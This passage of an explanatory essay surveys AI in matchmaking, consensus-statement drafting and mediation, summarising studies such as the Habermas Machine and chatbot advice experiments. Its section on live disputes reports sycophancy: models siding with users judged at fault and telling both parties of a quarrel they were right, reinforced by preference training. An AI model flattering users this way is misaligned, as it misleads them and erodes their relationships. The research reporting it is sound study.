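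The objection is right that nobody owes anyone a date and that a user may turn down anyone for any reason. The user's claim is stronger than Dana's in the book club, because refusing a partner concerns the user's own life, while Dana wanted to decide whom a whole group could meet. But the right to refuse a partner doesn't include a right to a tool that hides everyone of a particular race, and it certainly doesn't include a right to influence what other users see.

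An ordinary ranking system can give users that influence by accident. Suppose 90% of users like 20% of the profiles they see, regardless of race, and the other 10% do the same except that they never like a Black person's profile. Black users' profiles then get likes 18% of the time, while otherwise identical profiles get them 20% of the time. If the app shows everyone only the profiles with the highest average like rate, the 10% have in effect removed Black users from everyone's screen, including the screens of the 90% who had no racial preference.

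de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024), in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*, discuss a legal case about a matching algorithm. The Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its algorithm discriminated against users who weren't white. In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination. The ruling concerned what the algorithm did, and it left users free to turn people down.

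In *Debiasing Desire* (2018), Hutson, Taft and colleagues argue that platforms can change patterns of discrimination through design without overriding users' decisions. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) lists three places to do this: search filters, the matching algorithm, and community policies and messages.

The layout of a profile can also affect racial bias. In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos (2022) ran an experiment with 1,907 people on a simulated dating site. With the usual swipe design, which shows the photo first, participants were biased against Black people even if they had said that race didn't matter to them. The bias shrank significantly when the site showed answers to questions the participant cared about first, and the name and photo last. Asking people to reconsider their choice after seeing more information didn't reduce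 the bias, even in combination with the new order. The successful design brought people's choices closer to what they said they wanted, so it is hard to describe it as interference with their preferences.

Ma and Gajos also argue that a platform cannot stay neutral. They cite reports that the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel kept recommending same-race matches to users who had stated no racial preference. An app that infers preferences this way can sort users by race without offering a race filter.

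Removing race filters has drawbacks. Some Black users look for Black partners to avoid racism, and Ma and Gajos consider this much less troubling than the exclusion of minorities. A ban blocks both, and to make an exception the app would have to judge users' motives or decide which groups qualify. Users may also waste likes on people who will never like them back. The app can reduce this by showing a profile first to the person more likely to refuse, and showing that person's profile to the other user only after a like.

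A reasonable policy would offer no race filter by default, let users decline anyone, and keep one user's refusals from lowering a person's rank for others. The operator would also need to check how often the system shows users people from each racial group, since it can learn to filter by race without being told to.

### Friends and colleagues

Introductions also shape professional networks. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances, or weak ties, are especially useful for finding work because they hear about jobs that close friends don't. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) tested this with experiments on LinkedIn's "People You May Know", which suggests new contacts. Over five years, LinkedIn randomly varied the algorithm for more than 20 million people, so some received more suggestions likely to produce weak ties.

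Weak ties led to more job moves, but the weakest ties weren't always the most useful. Moderately weak ties helped most when the researchers measured strength by the number of shared contacts, while the weakest ties helped most when they measured it by how much people interacted. Weak ties were more useful in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, and strong ties were more useful in those that don't.

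A recommender that suggests only the people a user is most likely to accept could therefore keep that user from finding a job. But the experiment doesn't show how many jobs better introductions would create in total. If an acquaintance tells Ana about a vacancy and she gets the job, someone else doesn't. Well-connected members may get some jobs that would otherwise have gone to people with fewer contacts.

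Recommending people who share many friends can also separate groups that have no wish to avoid each other. Suppose Dana's book club has six members, who all know each other except that Omar and a newcomer haven't met. Those two share four friends. Dana also knows Priya from another club, so Omar and Priya share one friend. An algorithm that counts shared friends will suggest the newcomer to Omar before it suggests Priya, and the new link makes his club more closely knit.

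Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated this process in *Link Recommendation Algorithms and Dynamics of Polarization in Online Social Networks*. Linking people with many shared contacts produced networks in which opinions polarised easily, even though nobody chose friends by opinion. When contact with opposing views moved some people toward those views and others away from them, linking people from different parts of the network moderated opinions overall. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how people react to disagreement. A platform could find out how its members react by randomising its suggestions, as LinkedIn did, and measuring members' attitudes as well as their new contacts.

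### Matchmakers that interview their users

The newest dating services replace much of the browsing with a conversation. The South China Morning Post reports that Marie Lansley, a user of Known in San Francisco, spent about 15 minutes telling its AI voice about her upbringing, past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later the app offered her one match, with a written explanation of why they might be compatible. He wasn't her type, and she didn't want to pay the US$15 fee to meet him.

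An interview can reveal things that a profile omits, and an operator that makes few introductions has less reason to overload popular users. This kind of matchmaking also gives the operator more control. Someone who gets one introduction in several weeks can't tell whom the matchmaker passed over, whereas a user who browses can notice that everyone on the screen is white. If the user describes a "type", the system may also infer a racial preference that the user never stated.

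Unlike a fee for each message, a fee for each meeting rewards a dating app for introductions that both people accept, so sending everyone to the same few users earns little. But the app earns as much from a bad date as from a good one, and after a bad date both people may pay again.

Public operators may have other goals. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tokyo lets AI play matchmaker*, reports that the city's AI-powered dating app has produced 265 marriages since 2024, as part of an effort to raise Japan's birth rate. We can't tell from this figure how many marriages the app caused, because people who join a city's marriage scheme are probably keener to marry than most single people, and some would have found a partner anyway.

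Suppose the app had 10,000 members and both partners in every couple were among them. The 265 marriages would then involve 530 people, or 5.3% of members. If 4% of similar people married over the same period without the app, the app would account for at most 130 of the 530. If 6% did, members would have married at a lower rate than non-members, unless enough of them also married people they met elsewhere. The number of marriages can't distinguish these cases, even when the membership is known. It also doesn't show whether the AI chose better partners than a simple search by age and district would have.

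The city could learn more by admitting applicants in random order and comparing early members with people still on the waiting list. It would have to count all marriages in both groups, including those between people who met outside the app, because the app may change whom people marry but not whether they marry. Comparing members who get the AI's suggestions with members who get simpler ones would test the matching itself. As in CoupLink's trial, the city would do better to randomise whole areas than individual members, but it would need many more areas.

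## Writing a statement a divided group can accept

A group that a mediator has brought together may need a common text, such as a tenants' letter to a landlord or the book club's rule on who may come. A consensus statement is a text written so that members who disagree can all endorse it to some degree. A language model can write dozens of drafts in seconds, but it is harder to predict which draft each member would accept and to decide how to weigh one member's acceptance against another's.

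### From opinions to a draft

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system on which much of the later work draws. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in small groups to discuss political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit. The system works as follows:

1. Each member writes a short opinion.
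2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads one member's opinion and one candidate at a time, and predicts how strongly that member would agree.
4. A welfare function combines the predictions into a score for each candidate. The main version used the average.
5. The members see the candidate with the highest score and rate it on a seven-point scale.

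The researchers also used the ratings as training data. They trained the drafting model on statements that people had rated highly for quality and the reward model to predict which of two statements a person would prefer, then repeated the cycle.

In the speed limit example, one participant wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, while the other two were mostly content with the current ones. The model wrote that the limits are appropriate and need stricter enforcement near schools, and that drivers need more education about fuel use and pollution. This statement kept the dissenter's concern about pollution, but used it to support driver education rather than lower limits.

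More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of models that had only been prompted. In about 41% of cases where a question divided a group, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion by another member 65% of the time, although the other members hadn't been trying to write a compromise.

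To check whether the model was simply writing things that almost anyone would like, the researchers silently left one or two of the five opinions out of some drafts. The people they left out agreed with the result less, by about 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about as highly as the others did. The text therefore depends on whose opinions go in, and an operator could drop someone's opinion and still get a statement that reads just as well.

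The choice of welfare function (average, product or minimum) did not reliably change either the average rating or the rating of the least satisfied member. Bakker and colleagues point out that the statements with the best average already took minority views into account. Another possible reason is that 16 drafts by the same model are too similar for the choice of function to matter much. In that case, the drafting model influences the result more than the welfare function does.

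### The Habermas Machine

A larger study from the same laboratory, Google DeepMind, involved 5,734 people in the UK (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). The researchers named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

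Unlike the earlier system, the new one converts the predicted ratings into rankings and applies a voting rule, so it doesn't need to compare how strongly different people feel. The rule also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote, which is what happened with the two floors of the Chinese restaurant. The new system adds a round of criticism, in which members rank several drafts, criticise the winner in private, and then rank a set of revised drafts. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

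Members preferred the revised winner to the initial winner in 64% to 68% of cases. People may like a text more just because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised drafts ignored the criticism. Members ranked the drafts that used the criticism higher.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including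 the minority view. The mediators weren't professionals and had no round of criticism, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator.

The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They scored each group by subtracting the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides can move a group's score by 40 points, so this rise is equivalent to about one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

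Reading other people's views wasn't enough to produce this change. Another 372 people rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their groups were as divided afterwards as before. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. Having a go-between propose a text may therefore matter more than whether the go-between is an AI.

The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more than their share of weight, although members' own positions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The researchers used software to place each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one, probably because the minority had more to criticise.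 The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

### One text or several

Suppose nine neighbours want to write to the council about traffic on their street. Three want to close it to cars, three want to close it during school hours, and three want to keep it open. The table shows how a member of each group would rate four statements from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Close it | Close it in school hours | Keep it open |
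|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the street to cars" | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| "Close it during school hours" | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| "Keep the street open" | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| "Make the street safe and convenient for all" | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the mediator has to choose one statement and aims for agreement, it will pick the last one, which has the highest sum, product and minimum of ratings. Everyone can sign it, but the council won't learn whether to close the street. If the mediator may send three statements, it can aim to represent the neighbours' views instead by sending the first three, since each neighbour rates one of them 6. The council then learns what people want but has no single text that all nine support.

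*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines a representative set of statements. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement is matched to about *n*/*k* people. The set has balanced justified representation if, for every possible statement and every threshold θ, there is no group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate that statement at θ or higher but each rate their matched statement below θ. The possible statements include ones that nobody has written yet.

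Three copies of the vague statement would fail this test. The three neighbours who want the street open are a third of the group and would each rate "Keep the street open" 6, but they are matched to a statement they rate only 4. The test works because it entitles each person to one statement that fits them well. If the mediator instead maximised people's average rating of the whole set, it would choose the three vague copies, which average 4 for everyone, over the three specific statements, which average between 2.7 and 3.3.

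The researchers' procedure builds the set one statement at a time. A language model searches for the statement that some group of *n*/*k* people would rate highest, counting only the lowest rating in the group. The procedure assigns those people to the statement, sets them aside, and repeats the search with everyone else. Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting set always has balanced justified representation if the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement.

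Real models do neither. GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers used it to condense the views of 100 US residents on abortion into five statements, then showed these to another 100 people and matched each statement to 20 of them. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". These ratings show that people recognised their own view, but not that anyone found the other four statements acceptable.

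A larger set of statements can include smaller groups but takes longer to read. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) let the user set a total length, such as 100 words, rather than the number of statements. The procedure can divide that length among any number of statements. Their guarantee is approximate but allows for errors in the model's predictions.

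A group could also settle for a text that most members prefer to the status quo. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon simulate a process in which everyone starts alone with their ideal text. An AI mediator then proposes compromises around which people can form coalitions, and stops when one coalition contains a majority. If the street is open now, the six neighbours who want some kind of closure could reach a decision, though not a consensus, by agreeing to close it during school hours without the other three.

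### Building fairness into the wording

The Habermas Machine holds its simulated election only after a model has written the drafts. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this gives the model control of the agenda, because a compromise it never drafts can't win. They treat writing as a Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions in which the state is the text so far and each action is the next token.

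A separate language model represents each person, with that person's opinion in its prompt. The probability the model assigns to a continuation represents how much the person would like that text. In Blair and Larson's example, one person favours solar power and the other nuclear, and the text begins "We should". Both models assign "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. For the next phrase, "with a diverse portfolio", they assign 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying each model's probabilities gives that person's utility for the whole sentence.

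| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Blair and Larson's first method produces a lottery over complete texts. It finds the lottery with the highest product of expected utilities, then converts this into a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next token. The lottery is in the core, which means that no subgroup could do better with its share of influence. More exactly, a subgroup *S* of the *n* people has an objection to a lottery *p* if there is another lottery *p*′ such that

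(|*S*| / *n*) × *Uᵢ*(*p*′) ≥ *Uᵢ*(*p*) for every member *i* of *S*,

with a strict improvement for at least one of them. Here |*S*| is the number of people in the subgroup and *Uᵢ* is person *i*'s expected utility.

Given the neighbours' ratings, always choosing the vague statement is in the core. Three neighbours control a third of the probability, so they could give themselves at most 6/3 = 2, which is less than the 4 they get from the vague statement. Larger subgroups can't improve on 4 either. But if everyone rated the vague statement only 2, the six who want some closure could object. They control two-thirds of the probability and could put one-third on each of their two statements, giving each of them 6/3 + 3/3 = 3. The core therefore excludes a vague statement only if people rate it low enough.

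The guarantee applies before the draw, but the neighbours would still end up with one letter, and those who dislike it may not be consoled by having had a fair chance. The guarantee also covers only the texts the software considers, since the software can't search every possible sentence.

The second method looks for a single statement that is best for the least satisfied person. It uses beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the four most promising. This method has no formal guarantee, so Blair and Larson tested it on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the least satisfied stand-in. Perplexity is lower, and the score better, when the stand-in assigns the wording a higher probability.

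| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Prompted version of the Habermas Machine | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

This comparison is biased towards beam search, which chose its words using the same model and the same kind of score that were then used to judge the results. The original Habermas Machine used a different model, whose style may simply have been less familiar to the stand-ins. No people rated the statements. In a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the stand-ins' probabilities correlated with people's actual ratings, but Blair and Larson call the correlation somewhat low. The Habermas Machine has weaker theory behind it, but there is much better evidence that people accept its statements.

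### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

In most of these experiments, strangers with nothing at stake answered questions about public policy. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups.

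The organisers first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group discussed its values, hopes and red lines, meaning the acts it would not commit or accept from others. Some red lines matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not themselves talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such results with all three groups before bringing them together.

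In each dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. Software estimated the missing votes and selected answers that had high support even in the group that liked them least, along with some chosen using the model behind Community Notes, the crowd-written notes on the social network X. GPT-4 models then combined the selected answers into clearer statements. Native speakers checked the wording, and representatives of every side reviewed it. All participants then voted on the final text, with no AI involved in the final count.

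About 120 people joined the last dialogue, which produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Every statement had at least 84% support in each group. The demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages ranked first, with at least 92% support in each group. The organisers judged each statement by its lowest level of support in any group, so a large group couldn't outvote a small one.

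With language models, a drafting step that can take months of negotiation took a few hours. The project had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the agreement depended on AI. The participants already worked for peace and had chosen to join, and Konya and colleagues warn against treating the participants' views as those of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

### Vague wording

Dana and Omar could probably both sign a statement that every member of the book club should feel welcome and comfortable. They would still disagree about whether Omar may come on Tuesday, and each could later quote the statement against the other.

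The peacebuilders' statements show that a divided group can agree on specific demands, such as a ceasefire or an end to occupation and settlement expansion. But the demand to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest support of the ten statements, with 84% in the least supportive group, compared with 96% for recognising both peoples' right of self-determination. Konya and colleagues say that methods based only on agreement may favour bland statements, and they want an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) addresses a related problem, using data from the Habermas Machine study.

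Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who developed the Habermas Machine, report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that its statements were informative in groups of five but could become short and bland in much larger ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. This keeps each step small enough for people to check, but it could lose views that are common but thinly spread. If one person at every table holds the same view and each table's statement omits it, the first stage drops a view held by 100 people.

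Their other, more promising suggestion is to write a statement that records both what the group agrees on and what it doesn't. The book club could write that excluding a member requires a vote, and that members disagree about whether a simple majority is enough. This is less satisfying than a consensus, but the club would know what to discuss next.

### The drafter's influence

A mediator that writes the group's statement may also change what people think. In the Habermas Machine study, the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected the initial views of others in the group. The statement may have helped people understand each other, or its fluent wording may have persuaded them.

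The study's virtual citizens' assembly had 200 participants, representative of the UK population, who met in groups to discuss the same nine questions. On several questions, groups that had no contact with each other shifted their views in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

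Independent groups may converge because one side has better arguments, but they would also converge if the same machine nudged them all in the same direction. The researchers tested whether groups moved further toward a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out some influence. The test also covered only which side a statement took, and a drafter can influence people in other ways, such as by presenting one side's reasons more vividly.

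Participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, though people don't always notice when something has influenced them. Tessler and colleagues stress that the machine's texts are proposals, which people can criticise and reject. They also suggest showing each member how the system predicts they will rank the drafts, so that the member can correct the prediction. This would particularly help people whose writing style makes the reward model's predictions less accurate. It might also help someone who wants to manipulate the result, since the system treats members' stated opinions as sincere.

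Some people may not want an AI drafter. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. But they were judging the idea and hadn't seen any AI-written statements.

### Agreeing without meeting

Members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to each other. Each person uses the machine privately, which makes it easier to be frank and harder for a confident speaker to dominate. But two people can also endorse the same text without having listened to each other or conceded anything in person.

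*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, goal and voting rule implies a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine CACM, calls for AI to strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

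The developers concede that their method may do little for trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy people support on paper can fail if they don't trust each other enough to carry it out. But they argue that groups have different needs. A committee that has to agree on the wording of a document may not need its members to become closer, and a written process can include thousands of people who could never meet. Participants also often reported learning about other people's views.

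That defence works better for the neighbours' letter than for the book club, whose members have to spend an evening together after they agree on the rule. It is even weaker when AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, as in *Habermolt* (2026), a system designed to save participants time reading and writing.

In the peacebuilder project, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed a red line that Israeli Jews had set against justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. Some feared that it would forbid any discussion of why the attack had happened. After talking it through, they agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not. This distinction was one of the project's most useful results, and people in the project then used it to talk about other difficult subjects.

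## Stepping into a live dispute

People often take a dispute to an AI system long before anyone suggests a mediator. Suppose Dana tells her own chatbot that Omar talks over everyone at the book club and asks whether she was right to leave him out. The chatbot has only her account, and the easiest way to please her is to agree. A language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily is called sycophancy.

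### An assistant that hears one side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned. When people answered general requests for advice, they endorsed the asker's actions or plans in 39% of cases. The models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

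The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel for which the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the endorsing model felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants in those also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

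Participants still rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return for similar advice. Developers who train models on such ratings will tend to reinforce the behaviour. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a measure of this kind of sycophancy, found that preference datasets used in training reward it too.

Someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend usually wants to keep the friend. Suppose Dana and Omar were both partly at fault and each consulted a chatbot. If each was then as likely to apologise as the people who wrote those messages, and they acted independently, the chance that neither apologised would be 6% with critical chatbots and 25% with flattering ones. Both might be pleased with the advice and still lose the friendship.

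The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may be due to criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been with no advice. They also measured what people said they would do, not whether the relationships recovered.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested whether chatbots tell both sides of a quarrel what they want to hear. They took 1,000 quarrels from the same forum, wrote to each chatbot once from each party's perspective, and asked for a one-word verdict. In spring 2026, Gemini 3 Flash cleared both parties in about 21% of quarrels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%. The ideal rate may be above zero, since sometimes nobody is at fault.

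Those figures come from the websites ordinary users visit. When the researchers tested the same models through the interfaces for software developers, ChatGPT's rate was only 20%, while DeepSeek's was 82%. Most research on sycophancy uses the developer interfaces, so its results can be far from what Dana and Omar would hear.

### Four decisions in a group chat

An assistant in the book club's group chat can read both Dana's and Omar's messages, but it has to act while they are still talking. It must notice that the conversation has broken down, decide whether to speak, and choose whom to address and what to say.

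Noticing a breakdown is hard because most messages are harmless. Suppose a busy group sends 200 messages a day and two of them mark a real breakdown. If the assistant recognises 90% of breakdowns and wrongly flags 5% of other messages, it will catch about two real problems a day and raise about ten false alarms. If it spoke up every time it flagged a message, it would mostly interrupt people who were getting on well.

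Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a system that checks a group chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it finds one, a language model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: a summary, a nudge to someone who has been quiet, and an argument against the option the group seems to be settling on. The system speaks only if the highest score is above 70, in which case another model call writes the message. If someone posts in the meantime, the system discards its message and starts again.

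The assistant must also choose between addressing one person and addressing everyone. A private note telling Omar that he keeps interrupting would spare him embarrassment, but Dana wouldn't know that anyone had dealt with the problem. A public note would reassure her but might humiliate him.

An AI system that steps into a dispute could summarise, ask a question, propose a compromise or help people with their own words. Earlier research took the last approach, using language models to suggest how people in divisive conversations could phrase their messages so that others would feel understood. This leaves more control with the sender, who can ignore the suggestion, but it does little for someone who isn't writing.

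### Mediating between simulated negotiators

*ProMediate* tests how well a mediator makes these decisions. Its six scenarios come from negotiation exercises used at Harvard Law School. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiate the price and terms of a new drug. Language models play the parties, each with a ranking of the options on every topic. The researchers varied how the parties behave. Competing parties hold firm positions, avoiding parties put off contentious topics and settle the easier ones first, and accommodating parties are open to compromise. In a general mode, the parties are given no particular style.

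The researchers compared two mediator designs with having no mediator. The generic mediator has simple instructions about when and how to intervene. The social mediator looks for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and communication failures. If the trouble seems urgent enough, it drafts three strategies and uses the one it rates highest.

The main measure is the change in consensus. A language model scores how much each pair of parties agrees on each topic, and the change is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. The table shows this change, in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over 30 conversations.

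| Parties' behaviour | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| General | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator helped most with competing parties, where it added 3.6 points over the generic one. With avoiding parties, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Perhaps the parties were making progress on the easy topics, and the mediators kept returning them to the hard ones. The book club's assistant might make the same mistake if it insisted that Dana and Omar discuss their quarrel when they were about to let it drop.

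Other measures cover how quickly a mediator responds when agreement falls, how much agreement grows for each mention of a topic, whether the trend improves after an intervention, and how skilful the intervention was. With competing parties, the social mediator responded much sooner than the generic one, but each of its interventions was followed by a smaller improvement, so its advantage may have come from intervening more often.

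An intervention's skill score also had almost no correlation (0.01) with the improvement that followed it. The researchers suggest that good mediation can bring hidden disagreements into the open, so agreement falls before it rises. That is plausible, but the skill score may also reward messages that only sound like good mediation. Experiments with simulated parties can't settle the question, because those parties don't have to live with the agreement.

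### Training a model by making it negotiate

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, tried to teach a model to resolve conflicts by having it argue with itself. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the best quality. The training works as follows:

1. The model plays one persona and a frozen copy of it plays the other, for up to seven rounds.
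2. After each round, a separate language model judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they have, the model writes up the solution, and the judge scores it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency". This goal combines knowledge, concern for others, the power to act, and the ability to adapt and grow.
4. If they never agree, the score is zero.
5. The process runs eight times for each dilemma, and training makes the dialogues with above-average scores more likely.

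Each adjustment depends on the dialogue's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four dialogues score 4 and the other four fail and score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 2, so the successful dialogues get +1 and the failures get −1. The adjustments apply to the words of the dialogue and not to the final write-up, so the model learns how to negotiate more than how to present the result.

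The researchers compared this model with the original and with one trained on the same goal without negotiation. Another language model judged pairs of solutions to 100 new conflicts. The model trained without negotiation beat the original in 58% of comparisons on Collective Agency, but in only 42% on conflict resolution. The model trained to negotiate beat the original on conflict resolution in 63% of comparisons, and beat the model trained without negotiation in 73%.

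Training a model toward an admirable goal can make it worse at reconciling people who disagree. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The model trained without negotiation advised the therapist to help the client inform the authorities anonymously. The judge found this advice vague. The model trained with negotiation advised the therapist to guide the client to come forward voluntarily.

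Both trained models also reached agreement in fewer rounds than the original (about 1.7 versus 2.1), although one produced worse solutions, so quick agreement isn't a reliable sign of a good solution. The evidence is also limited because no people judged the results, every negotiation had only two sides, and the researchers didn't test which part of the training mattered.

### Experiments with human groups

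Three randomised experiments put AI facilitators into live text conversations between people. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups of five had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, and those facts made the wrong city look best, so the group had to share what they knew to find the right one. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a reminder to share information, some had an ordinary participant as facilitator, and some had the language model GPT-4o.

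Córdova and colleagues gave groups of three a similar task, choosing the best of three job candidates. Their facilitator wrote either to the whole group or to each member privately. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide a real donation budget, a task with no correct answer. The table compares groups with and without an AI facilitator.

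| Experiment | Participation | Agreement and decisions | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues, 281 groups | Every member added a fact in 61% of groups, up from 39% | 23% chose the best city, compared with 31%; not a significant difference | No clear difference |
| Parisi and colleagues, 225 groups | Turns no more evenly shared | No significant gain in agreement | People preferred having a facilitator |
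| Córdova and colleagues, 138 groups | Words no more evenly shared | 56.5% agreed on the best candidate, up from 32.6% | No difference in ratings of the discussion |

Participation in the first experiment probably rose because the AI called on people. It addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. In the donation experiment, many people said they liked the AI because it included everyone, but the quieter members' share of the conversation hadn't grown. A facilitator that thanks people and repeats their points can make them feel heard without giving them more of a say, so an operator that relies on surveys could easily miss the difference.

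The first and third experiments gave conflicting results on whether facilitation improves decisions. One likely reason is that in one experiment all five members started out favouring the same wrong city, while in the other the information about the candidates pointed each member to a different person. An early majority for the wrong answer is harder to shift. But Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model and had it argue against hasty agreement, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

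Their measure of success required a unanimous vote for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were more likely to be unanimous overall, so some of the improvement may come from persuading the last holdout in groups that already had a correct majority. That persuasion is useful when the majority is right, but in the book club, where there may be no right answer, the same pressure could just wear Omar down.

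### Neutrality, consent and confidentiality

Human mediators usually promise to be neutral, to act only with the parties' consent, and to keep what each party tells them confidential. An AI mediator can fail to be neutral without favouring anyone. Parisi and colleagues' AI facilitators had no stake in the donations, but groups gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women with one style of facilitation than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with another. The researchers noticed that the AI often repeated the splits people had proposed, which may have made an unusual suggestion the starting point for everyone's arguments. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the mechanism would apply to any mediator that summarises.

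Consent is also less clear than in human mediation, where both parties normally agree to a mediator before the talks begin. One member can add an assistant to a group chat, and it reads everyone's messages in case a dispute breaks out. It would be better for the assistant to ask Dana and Omar whether they want help, and to stop if either says no. Silence shouldn't count as a yes, particularly from the person who joined the chat last.

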